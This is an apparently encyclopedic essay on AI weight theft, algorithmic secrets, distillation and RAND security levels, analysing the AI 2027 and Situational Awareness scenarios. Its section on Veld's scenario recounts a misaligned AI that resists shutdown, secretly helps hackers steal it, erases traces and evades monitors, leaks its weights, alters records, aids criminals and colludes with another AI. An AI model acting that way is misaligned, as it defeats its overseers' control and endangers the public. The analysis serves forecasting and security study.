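# Weight theft as the main route of proliferation in AI scenario narratives

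## What can be stolen and how AI capability spreads

Weight theft is the copying of a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, without the owner's permission. In two widely read accounts of the near future of AI, China catches up with the leading American developer through theft. Its agents take either the model itself or the unpublished methods behind it. But AI capability also spreads in other ways. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download. Others train their models on the answers of a competitor's model, or reach the same results through their own research. In a September 2026 advisory quoted by CyberScoop, three American security agencies called training on American models' answers "the core" of Chinese AI companies' development strategy.

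*AI 2027* is the more detailed of the two accounts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It is a month-by-month scenario with two endings, and in both, China steals the weights of the best American model in February 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors present the scenario as a forecast. They say their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that they are not recommending anything.

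*Situational Awareness* is a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, published in June 2024. Its many predictions support an argument that American AI companies should immediately start guarding their models and methods far better, with the government's help. While a forecast that features a theft is less credible the less likely the theft is, a warning like this one can be sound even if theft is improbable, provided the damage would be great enough.

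### Weights

A language model such as those behind ChatGPT is a neural network, a very long calculation whose outcome depends on billions or trillions of stored numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, first until the network predicts text well and then until it does useful work. The numbers then contain what the model has learned. The program that carries out the calculation is short by comparison and differs much less from one model to the next. So the expensive part of a model is a file, or often a set of files, and a copy works just as well as the original.

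The standard work on protecting that file is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), an American research institute. A thief avoids the cost of training, which they cite as $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two early frontier models (models among the most capable of their time). In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario he co-wrote, Dean (2025) puts the size of the weights at about 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which a frontier model leaked permanently, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

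According to RAND, someone with a copied weight file still needs compute and the model's architecture. Compute is the chips and computing time to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so in 2024. The architecture is the plan of how the numbers fit together, which an expert might be able to infer from the file.

That short list slightly understates what a thief needs. The largest AI chips of 2025 had just under 300 gigabytes of memory each, so a single copy of a 2-terabyte model has to be spread over at least seven of them, which must constantly exchange data. This takes specialised software and engineers who know how to tune it. Running thousands of copies takes a data centre. Still, all of this takes far less effort than training the model, and a holder that already has chips and staff can begin quickly. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on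 protecting AI models, pointed out in the talk *Security* that whoever has the weights can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

### Algorithmic secrets

Thieves can also take algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished techniques for training and running models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, sorts these secrets by the stage at which they apply. Some apply to the main training run, such as the design of the network or a better way of cleaning the data. Some apply after it, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Others make a finished model cheaper to run or more capable in use.

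Many of these secrets fit into a few sentences. Thiergart speaks of "a couple lines of code", and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Dean estimates that a spy has to get out about 1 kilobyte a month to keep up with a company's most useful secrets, compared with 2 terabytes for its weights. He calls this about a million times less data, but his figures give a factor of two billion. Secrets are also in more places than weights. Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading company had broad access to its secrets and could probably write them down from memory.

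Stolen weights and stolen secrets are useful to different thieves. A thief who has the chips to run stolen weights can have a working model the same week. A thief who steals a secret still needs the compute, data and researchers to train a model with it, but can then reuse it in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of someone obtaining the technique of training on human ratings before it was published. That person would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every language model they trained from then on much more useful.

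Weights and methods are not entirely separate, since weights can reveal some of the methods that went into them, and so can a product on sale. Competitors could see the idea of a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers, as soon as such models appeared. Other techniques leave no trace that an outsider could see. A secret may stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years, depending on how soon others find it on their own.

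### Four routes

Proliferation, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, can follow four routes. Theft has two rows in the table because stealing a model differs from stealing a method on almost every point.

| Route | What passes across | What the receiver must supply | Can the owner prevent it? | Does the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The complete model, released or not | Chips, software and staff to run it | Partly, at a cost that rises steeply with the attacker's means | Perhaps, and perhaps late |
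| Theft of algorithmic secrets | Methods | Chips, data and researchers to train a model | Only with great difficulty | Seldom |
| Open release | The complete model, usually with instructions | Chips and staff to run it | Yes beforehand, no afterwards | The owner decides on it |
| Independent replication | Only published research and the knowledge that the thing is possible | Everything, including the training | No | When the rival's model appears |
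| Distillation | Part of the model's behaviour | Access to the model, another model to train, chips | Partly, as long as it sells access | Often, from patterns of use |

Only weight theft can give another party a complete model that its owner has kept private. It is hard to say whether such a theft would become known. A transfer of several terabytes is conspicuous, and RAND counts the size of the file among the defender's advantages. But most intrusions by well-resourced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. The absence of a publicly known weight theft by a state is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. The loss of secrets is even harder to detect, because an employee who moves to a competitor takes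 them along without transferring any files.

Open release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. A thief would take the same sort of file, but with open release everyone gets it at once, and outside programmers soon write software to run it well. Release is also final, and RAND notes that guarding particular copies no longer has any value afterward. But the maker chooses which model to publish and can hold back its best one. *AI 2027* includes this route too. By early 2026 in the scenario, an open-weight model has caught up with the leading company's previous product, but the company already has a better one.

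Independent replication means reaching the same capability by training one's own model without stolen material. The original developer cannot forbid this and can only slow it by keeping its methods secret. Outsiders also find this route the hardest to distinguish from the others. When a rival releases a model of equal quality, the result may come from its own research, a stolen secret, or heavy use of someone else's model, and outsiders can seldom tell which from the finished product.

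Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer needs access to the teacher, for instance through a paid account, but does not get its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a common and legitimate method, which AI companies use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. RAND listed distillation among its 38 ways of attacking a model's weights, although the student has different weights from the teacher and is usually less capable.

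How much capability a model gains from training on another model's outputs depends on the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model from Meta, the student, on worked solutions by commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On school-level word problems, the student went from under 1% correct to between 52% and 55%, while training on bare questions and answers brought it only to 3%. On MATH, a harder set, the worked solutions brought it to between 12% and 16%, hardly better than the 11% it reached with bare answers. The student had only about 3 billion parameters, and a large one would probably have learned more of the harder material. The experiment also combined two ways that capability spreads, since the student came from an open release and the worked solutions came from paid access to closed models.

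*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested which of a teacher model's traits survive distillation. Students that saw only the teacher's text picked up much of its behaviour on standard tests, even when that text consisted of number sequences unrelated to the tests. They picked up little of a hidden behaviour the researchers had planted, a refusal set off by a particular trigger. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word could inherit considerably more of it, but companies rarely give customers the full set of probabilities. Broad ability seems to transfer better than rare behaviour, which may be one reason a distilled model can look closer to its teacher than it is. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, allowed for this possibility in April 2026 when he warned of foreign models that "appear to match" American ones at a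 fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

A company that sells access to its model can look for distillation in its traffic. Anthropic says it traced more than 16 million exchanges, made through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. Stopping distillation is harder than detecting it, because by the time the pattern is clear, the other company already has the answers, and new accounts can replace the blocked ones. An article on the law and policy site Just Security argues that the companies' technical defences have proven insufficient and that the government should turn to sanctions.

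### RAND's security levels

RAND developed a common scale for security against theft. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, and defined a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Both the follow-up report on secrets and *AI 2027* use this scale.

| Level | Attack to withstand | People | Duration | Budget up to | Examples of attackers |
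|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
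| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100, in various professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | A handful of operations worldwide |

The figures for people, time and money are rough equivalents and leave out other advantages an attacker may have. From SL4 upwards, the attacker can also intercept communications and count on legal protection at home. A state that already owns the necessary tools pays much less for one more operation than the listed budget. An insider at SL3 may have no budget; RAND put a disgruntled senior researcher in the same class as a ten-person criminal group because defending against either costs about the same.

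The stories depend on the step from SL4 to SL5. The most capable states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, so a company at that level is reasonably safe as long as it is one target among many. Once a government makes a single AI model its first priority, the budget for the attack grows a hundredfold. RAND is less confident about defending against such an attack. It writes that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class, but that one "could plausibly" claim the same for SL5.

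Dean made the definitions stricter for the scenario. A company reaches a level for weights if it has a 95% chance of withstanding an attack of that class aimed at stealing them within two months. He put secrets on a separate scale, as did Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in 2026, because a company can reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2.

In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with some well below that. Dean similarly put the security of model weights at the end of 2024 at SL2 for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps SL3 for Google. He thought secrets were much less well protected, and that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to get them.

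## The theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027 and a later version of the story

In *AI 2027*, the race between the United States and China is essentially between two companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent. *AI 2027* invented both to avoid singling out real companies. OpenBrain is the leading American developer, three to nine months ahead of its domestic competitors, and DeepCent is its Chinese counterpart. OpenBrain has a model called Agent-0 on sale in late 2025 and at first keeps its successor, Agent-1, for its own use. Agent-1 does many things well, but OpenBrain has built it above all to help with AI research. Its weights are therefore unusually valuable to a thief, because whoever copies them also gets a faster way to build the next model.

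The dates in *AI 2027* are fictional. According to a note added to the scenario in November 2025, 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI in its authors' forecasts, and their median estimates were somewhat later. Real progress has also been slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measurable progress during 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they raised to about 75% in July 2026. At 75% of the scenario's pace, counted from April 2025, a model like Agent-2 would appear in about August 2027 instead of January.

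### From the first worry to the theft

By early 2026, Agent-1 helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI, and the company's executives begin to worry about security. A year earlier, the worst they had to fear was a leak of algorithmic secrets. Now China could copy Agent-1 and gain almost the same speed-up. OpenBrain is at SL2, which AI 2027 describes as typical of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 employees. The roughly 5% of staff who work on security are good at it, but they have a lot to protect, and management mostly blocks measures that would slow research. The security staff are working towards SL3, and protection against states is still far off.

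In mid-2026, China's General Secretary, who has long distrusted software companies, decides on a national AI effort. DeepCent is short of chips and about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. The government begins to merge the country's AI research into a collective led by DeepCent. The companies share only ideas at first, but by the end of the year they also share their weights. Chinese intelligence has already been collecting OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, and it steps up its plans to steal OpenBrain's weights too. This is a much more complex operation because OpenBrain has reached SL3.

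The planners think they can steal a model with the help of their spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. So China's leaders have to either steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain's security becoming too strong to breach.

China's leaders wait for Agent-2 instead of stealing Agent-1, and a rough calculation with the scenario's numbers shows why waiting is attractive. By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 can double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and Agent-2 can triple it. The gain from stealing Agent-2 is therefore about twice the gain from stealing Agent-1, so waiting is the better choice if it cuts the chance of success by less than half. But this calculation leaves out the months of faster research that an early theft would have brought, which matter a lot in a race.

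Agent-2 arrives in January 2027. It is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but it judges which experiments are worth running only as well as a below-average OpenBrain scientist. OpenBrain trains it more or less continuously and updates the weights every day, so a stolen copy would be slightly out of date by the next morning. The company's safety team also finds that if Agent-2 escaped and wanted to survive on its own, it might be able to break into other servers and copy itself there. The tests do not show whether it would try.

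OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, citing the model's dangers. AI 2027 puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing this decision, and explains that the company would rather use the model for its own research and is still getting large improvements from further training. About 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, as do Chinese spies. The main text refers to "legions" of spies, but a footnote reduces this to several, often people whom China has coerced, for example through family members who live there. The Chinese leadership therefore knows more about the best American model than the American public does.

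In February, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute. The officials are most interested in its hacking ability. Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President, on the advice of people from the technology industry, only adds security requirements to the company's existing contract with the Defense Department.

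In *AI 2027*, the new security measures come too late. China's leaders have also understood what Agent-2 is worth, and they order the theft. The robbery is quick but follows years of infiltration. An insider with administrator rights helps the thieves, whether willingly, under pressure or unknowingly. The thieves take the weights in pieces from several servers and finish in under two hours. The online version has since changed some of the technical details but kept this outline, so the plot does not depend on one particular weakness.

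Early in the morning, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic detects an unusual transfer. It alerts the company's leaders, who inform the White House. The signs of a state operation are unmistakable. In an appendix to AI 2027, however, the thieves either deceive the live monitoring or switch it off. The two accounts fit together best if the alarm comes after most of the file has left.

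OpenBrain still learns of the theft much sooner than such intrusions are usually discovered. The thieves' hurry makes this plot choice defensible, but much of the later story depends on it. If OpenBrain had not noticed the theft, it would have had no particular reason to tighten its security that month, and China could have come back for the next model.

Russia tries to steal Agent-2 at the same time but fails because it started too late and has not placed its people where it needs them. Russian spies regularly obtain algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no notable AI project in which to use them. The failure fits the Chinese planners' reasoning that they would get only one chance. In this story, the access a state has built up over the preceding years matters more than the money and skill it can muster in the month of the theft.

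### The response at OpenBrain

The White House now supervises OpenBrain more closely and adds military and intelligence staff to its security team, whose first task is to prevent another theft of weights. The simplest reliable method would be to close every fast connection out of the data centres, but centres that train a model together have to exchange its weights quickly. The team therefore closes most of the external connections, monitors the links between the training centres more closely, and adds a layer of encryption to them. The President also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation.

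By May, officials consider the weights reasonably safe. OpenBrain's new best model, Agent-3, is a file of about 10 terabytes, several times the size of Agent-2. With so few fast connections left, a theft like the one in February would take more than three months. According to AI 2027, limiting the connections slows OpenBrain's research only a little. The scenario does not claim that these limits would stop a Chinese operation on the scale of SL5. American intelligence is confident only that it would see the preparations for one.

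OpenBrain's secrets remain hard to protect because its researchers work in an ordinary San Francisco office, go to parties and share flats with people from other AI companies. The government demands security clearances within two months for everyone who works on the models. OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some of its foreign staff, people with suspect political views, and employees who sympathise with AI safety concerns, who it fears might become whistleblowers. The company can spare them because AI now does so much of the research. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, still gets through the checks and continues to send secrets to Beijing. AI 2027 suggests possible motives, including blackmail and sympathy for the Chinese government, and allows that the spy may be mistaken about which country is receiving the information.

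The government finds this last spy in August by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees. By then China has learned the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. AI 2027 says that from here on the Chinese "will have to train their own models". After six months of escalation, some people in Beijing want to try to steal the weights again, perhaps by physically breaking into a data centre. This is now the moderate position, and AI 2027 calls its supporters doves. The hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes most of the chips for American AI.

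AI 2027 contains no further theft of weights after that of Agent-2, including in its two endings, which diverge in October 2027. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, the United States and China have both reached security level SL4 or SL5 by December, and neither can do decisive damage to the other by hacking. The scenario mentions other thieves only as a worry. When OpenBrain releases a smaller model called Agent-3-mini in July, the US government believes that terrorists who got hold of its weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. But the weights stay on OpenBrain's servers, and customers can use the model only through the company.

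### Open models and leaked secrets in the story

Capability also spreads without theft in *AI 2027*. Rivals catch up several times, but always with a model that OpenBrain has already replaced. When an open-weight model and several others match Agent-0 in early 2026, OpenBrain starts selling Agent-1. Later that year, when competitors seem to be closing in again, it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much to run. In July 2027, other American companies release models that come close to the automated programmer OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini and keeps the full Agent-3 for itself.

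Open release and independent replication therefore bring everyone else to roughly where OpenBrain was some months before. That position would be tolerable in an ordinary industry, but it gets worse over time in the scenario because OpenBrain's unreleased models speed up work on their own successors. The company also controls how far behind the public appears to be, because it can start selling a better model whenever a competitor comes close.

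Leaked secrets reveal more than open models do, because spies report on the methods OpenBrain is currently using. Yet China is falling behind on algorithms in mid-2026 even though secrets are leaking constantly. AI 2027 attributes this to China's weaker models. Leaked secrets cover only discoveries OpenBrain has already made, so DeepCent needs the weights to run a copy of Agent-2 that can work on new ones.

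Leaks matter much more after the theft. Agent-2 is the only model China steals, and OpenBrain replaces it within weeks. China receives the designs of the later systems from its last spy. Methods leak for half a year after the theft, and without those leaks AI 2027 would have needed a different explanation for China's position in August.

AI 2027 does not present distillation of a competitor's model as a route of proliferation. OpenBrain distills its own models, for example to make Agent-3-mini from Agent-3. DeepCent could have bought access to Agent-1 from early 2026 onwards and trained on its answers, but the scenario does not describe it doing so. This would have helped only up to a point, because OpenBrain never sells Agent-2. Outsiders therefore cannot collect its answers, study its behavior, or build something similar by trial and error.

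The argument that theft is the decisive route therefore depends on OpenBrain keeping its best models to itself. A company that sold each new model immediately would expose it much more to distillation and imitation, and would have less worth stealing.

### A theft with the model's help

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, published another version of the story, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* Veld wrote it during a research programme for people entering AI safety. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events and consider them at least plausible. Veld keeps the original dates so that he can change other things, and he expects much the same could happen in 2030 or 2035.

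He makes two main changes. OpenBrain now has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it. And Agent-4, the model OpenBrain completes in September 2027, resists being shut down. In both scenarios Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that training gave it different goals from the ones its developers intended. It is aware of the difference and secretly works against the developers.

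In the later version's close American race, capabilities spread through independent replication, which never happens in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain is the first to let its models reason in internal numbers instead of written text, which makes them more capable and harder to supervise, and NeuroMorph soon does the same. Elaris Labs holds back at first because it cannot monitor such a model well enough, then adopts the method once it can draw on NeuroMorph's research. None of them has to steal anything, and competition for customers and investors also pushes them to release strong models earlier. China, more than six months behind, still catches up by theft.

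The theft of Agent-2 happens much as it did before. China has spies in all three American companies, and its hackers steal the weights in what Veld calls a successful but "not subtle" operation. DeepCent trains the stolen model further and plans to release it as Deep-1. The White House sends military and intelligence staff to all three companies. In early summer, after a NeuroMorph model has caused four deaths in a hospital, Congress requires the companies to give their best models' weights to the Department of Energy for testing. This oversight is sensible, but it also creates another place from which the weights could be stolen.

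Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may discover its real goals and shut it down, so it prepares to escape. It could copy its own weights to an outside server. Veld has it keep this as a last resort, since it would then have little compute, no powerful ally, and no innocent explanation if anyone caught it. A Chinese theft would solve these problems, because DeepCent has large data centres and a model, Deep-1, that might cooperate, and OpenBrain would blame China if it found out. Chinese hackers often try to steal weights, and Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's security work, lets the next attempt succeed.

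The hackers copy Agent-4 in early October, using an approach similar to the one that got them Agent-2. Agent-4, which monitors the network in this version, helps them without their knowledge and removes the traces, and nobody at OpenBrain notices. In *AI 2027*, an AI system monitoring the network had raised the alarm in February.

This goes beyond RAND's security levels, which account for human insiders but not for an AI insider that runs much of the security and is better at hacking than any human. OpenBrain could buy stronger protection after the first theft and still lose the next model. Veld also does not explain what happened to the limits on outgoing data, which in *AI 2027* would have stretched a similar theft to more than three months. Presumably Agent-4 can get round them.

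Fear of theft helps put Agent-4 in that position. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain hands its cybersecurity to Agent-4 because the AI is so good at hacking and the danger from China is so great. American officials in the scenario come close to foreseeing Veld's plot. In August 2027, intelligence agencies worry that an AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary. They compare such an AI to Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital and came back with an army of the Aztecs' local enemies.

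*AI 2027* nevertheless considers it more likely that Agent-4 would stay where it was. As long as OpenBrain trusts Agent-4, it will help design its successor and can pass its own goals on to that model. An escape would risk this, since somebody would eventually notice. *AI 2027* also lists reasons why this view might be wrong: Agent-4 might find it difficult to pass on its goals, the race might keep OpenBrain from responding carefully, and a copy outside the company could act without asking anyone. Veld's plot weakens the main argument for staying, because a Chinese theft that everybody half expects attracts much less suspicion than an escape. In his comments on the scenario, Kokotajlo conceded that the slowdown ending has a flaw, because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down.

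At DeepCent, the staff give the stolen weights to Deep-1, which already does most of the work there, and ask it to learn what it can while watching for American tricks. Deep-1 is also misaligned. It starts a few copies of Agent-4, gets around the company's monitoring and agrees to join forces with them. Agent-4 then gives Deep-1 many algorithmic insights, which make it far more capable within weeks. Stealing the model is now close to stealing the methods behind it, because Agent-4 took part in the research and can explain it. With an ordinary model, a thief would have to work out from the weights how it was built.

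In early November, American intelligence agencies find that DeepCent has a vastly better model than it had less than two months before, and that China is ahead for the first time. They do not know why, because nobody in Washington has heard of the theft.

### From the stolen copy to a public one

By then both governments have turned against Agent-4. A whistleblower has made OpenBrain's internal concerns public, and after a week of tests with ambiguous results, the President has ordered the company to shut the model down. Agent-4 had already altered its records, including those about its part in the theft. DeepCent's experts are less worried, partly because Deep-1 has been steering them, but the company also freezes its copies as a precaution. Before the freeze is complete, Agent-4 sends its weights to a few cryptocurrency-mining sites and commercial data centres around the world.

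On 5 November it publishes the weights on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share models and code, and on file-sharing networks and dozens of underground forums. American authorities get them removed from the large sites, but by then too many people have copies. In about a month, a model that OpenBrain had kept to itself has become one that any government with enough chips can run.

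The result is the same as after an open release, although neither OpenBrain nor DeepCent wanted one or chose which model became public and when. DeepCent stole Agent-4 for its own use and would have had every reason to keep it private. The theft put a second copy of the model on DeepCent's computers, which had their own security gaps. If OpenBrain had held the only copy, shutting it down there would have come much closer to stopping the model. Agent-4 might still have copied itself out directly, but with less time to prepare and without help from Deep-1.

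Agent-4 mainly targets governments, since they have the most compute and power. It writes to the leaders of several dozen countries and claims that the United States shut it down because it refused to serve American dominance. The United States threatens any country that runs the model with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. It offers countries that refrain 15% of its own AI compute and access to Elara-3, the best model from Elaris Labs, if they let American inspectors look for Agent-4 in their large data centres. More than a dozen governments, including India, Brazil and Russia, decline the offer and cautiously start using Agent-4 for minor tasks. They would rather have a model on their own machines than depend on access that the United States could withdraw.

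The inspection method identifies a model by characteristic traces in its behaviour, and Veld describes it as highly uncertain. If a model could disguise itself, inspectors would have to examine everything a data centre was running. Criminal and terrorist groups have also obtained Agent-4 through the leak. Agent-4 helps them on purpose, because governments with a crime problem are quicker to give it a role in policing and cyberdefence. When this becomes known, Agent-4 claims that the criminals tricked it into ignoring its rules.

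Anyone who holds the weights of a present-day model can retrain it, but Veld's story assumes that Agent-4 protects its goals too well for retraining to threaten it. Agent-4 can also refuse tasks that do not suit it or quietly do them badly, so it has little to lose by giving itself away. The governments that download it believe they have finally escaped their dependence on the United States, and they have as far as the weights and chips are concerned. If they could also change Agent-4's goals, publication would be a much worse plan, because it would give them a powerful tool that they might turn against Agent-4.

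At the end of Veld's story, an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre brings the world close to war in December 2027. The AI systems then negotiate a treaty with each other, and the governments sign it. Under a secret part of the treaty, humanity keeps the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe. Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but said he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the role-playing exercises his group runs. Such exercises can show which plots seem natural to people who have thought a great deal about AI, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a model is to help someone steal it.

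## Situational Awareness and the theft of algorithmic secrets

In *AI 2027* and in Veld's later version of the story, the decisive thefts are of weights, and leaked methods mostly help China keep up between those thefts. In *Situational Awareness*, published in 2024, Aschenbrenner considered algorithmic secrets more important for the time being and thought that securing weights "doesn't matter that much right now". He called the failure to protect algorithmic secrets "probably the most likely way" for China to stay competitive. In his account, weights become decisive only when a model is close to doing AI research by itself, although *Situational Awareness* is commonly summarized as predicting that China will steal the best American model.

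### The argument of "Lock Down the Labs"

The essay's chapter on security, "Lock Down the Labs", depends on a forecast made earlier in the essay. Aschenbrenner found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher, which is what he means by artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, perhaps a year later, and expected it to give the first country that had it an overwhelming military advantage. The American lead would then be a matter of national defence, but would be worth little if China could copy the results.

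The urgency depends on those dates. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that drastic measures would be unnecessary if AGI took ten years longer. He was right about how much of the policy depends on the timeline, although most of his technical doubts, such as the claim that language models cannot reason, are now outdated.

Aschenbrenner next argues that China can steal what it wants. He lists what state hackers and spies have done in ordinary times, including taking over any iPhone using only its phone number and getting into a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection. He expects them to do far more once AI becomes the first priority of every intelligence agency. That expectation is an extrapolation, and he concedes that China was probably not yet making its most extreme efforts.

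Aschenbrenner thought American companies were hardly defending themselves. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. Thousands of people across the industry knew the most important secrets, and almost none had had a background check. His best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who pasted AI code into Apple's notes app, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a private account. He thought Ding was caught only because of other mistakes, such as promptly starting companies in China. Competitors also recruit, and Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, wrote to nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

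*Situational Awareness* argues that algorithmic secrets needed strong protection years before weights did. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon be out of date, but companies were already working on the methods they would need for AGI, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, and training on text written by AI. A method that leaked in 2024 would still be useful in 2027. *Situational Awareness* also calls for work on protecting weights to start immediately, because it requires new kinds of data centres and would take years.

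Aschenbrenner is more hopeful than Dean about keeping secrets. Dean counted around 1,000 insiders at a leading company, but Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, and that a company can vet and monitor that many. He points to trading firms, which keep their advantage even though their staff could give it all away in an hour's conversation. The comparison is encouraging, although trading firms mostly worry about competitors and seldom about foreign intelligence services.

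### Converting secrets into compute

Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed to train an equally good model by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2. At that rate, a lead of L years in methods is equivalent to having 10^(0.5 × L) times as much compute. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and equated this lead with having 10 to 100 times as much compute, which corresponds to two to four years.

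Suppose an American developer trains a model on 30,000 chips in three months, using methods three years ahead of a Chinese competitor's. To match the model in the same time, the competitor would need about 32 times as many chips, or almost a million. If it has only 10,000, it is short by a factor of about 95, which equals nearly four years of progress in methods. Stealing the methods would leave only the threefold shortage of chips, which equals about one year of progress, and so would close three-quarters of the gap.

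This is also why he thought American policy was inconsistent. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which he guessed made compute about three times as expensive for Chinese developers. A year's worth of leaked methods would cancel that effect.

The yearly rate has held up well. According to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle found the essay's trends in compute and algorithms "roughly supported". If anything, the rate was too low, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. The table applies both rates to leads of different lengths.

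| Lead in methods | Worth in compute at 3.2-fold a year | Worth in compute at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 36 times |
| 4 years | 100 times | 1,300 times |

At either rate, secrets are worth a great deal if the lead is several years and not much if it is a few months.

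Aschenbrenner thought that algorithms and compute contributed about equally to progress. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. By a rough calculation, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform that many operations in three months at 40% of their maximum speed. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, he also thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding this amount in any one training run.

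If Kaplan is right, there is more to steal than Aschenbrenner supposed, and more parties have enough chips to use it. The second point alarmed backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, because some plans for controlling AI rely on monitoring the large data centres and letting methods circulate freely. Another forum user replied that "most" means Anthropic's very best models may have needed more. Kaplan also has an interest in the claim, since he was arguing against limits based on how well a model predicts text, and Anthropic wants laws to cover models trained with less compute than current laws do. Still, he is in a position to know, and the statement fits the outside estimates.

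The conversion into compute leaves out the fact that many methods help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a technique might save 10% at a small scale but quadruple the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A thief with few chips would therefore gain less from the same secret than its owner does.

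Some of the progress also comes from better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, and nobody can pass on a dataset in conversation. The same is true of much of reinforcement learning, where Aschenbrenner correctly expected the next important secrets to be. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well before reinforcement learning, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. The idea behind such gains can be explained briefly, but Anthropic now uses thousands of separate practice environments to carry it out, and a thief with only the idea would have to build their own.

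### The theft he feared most

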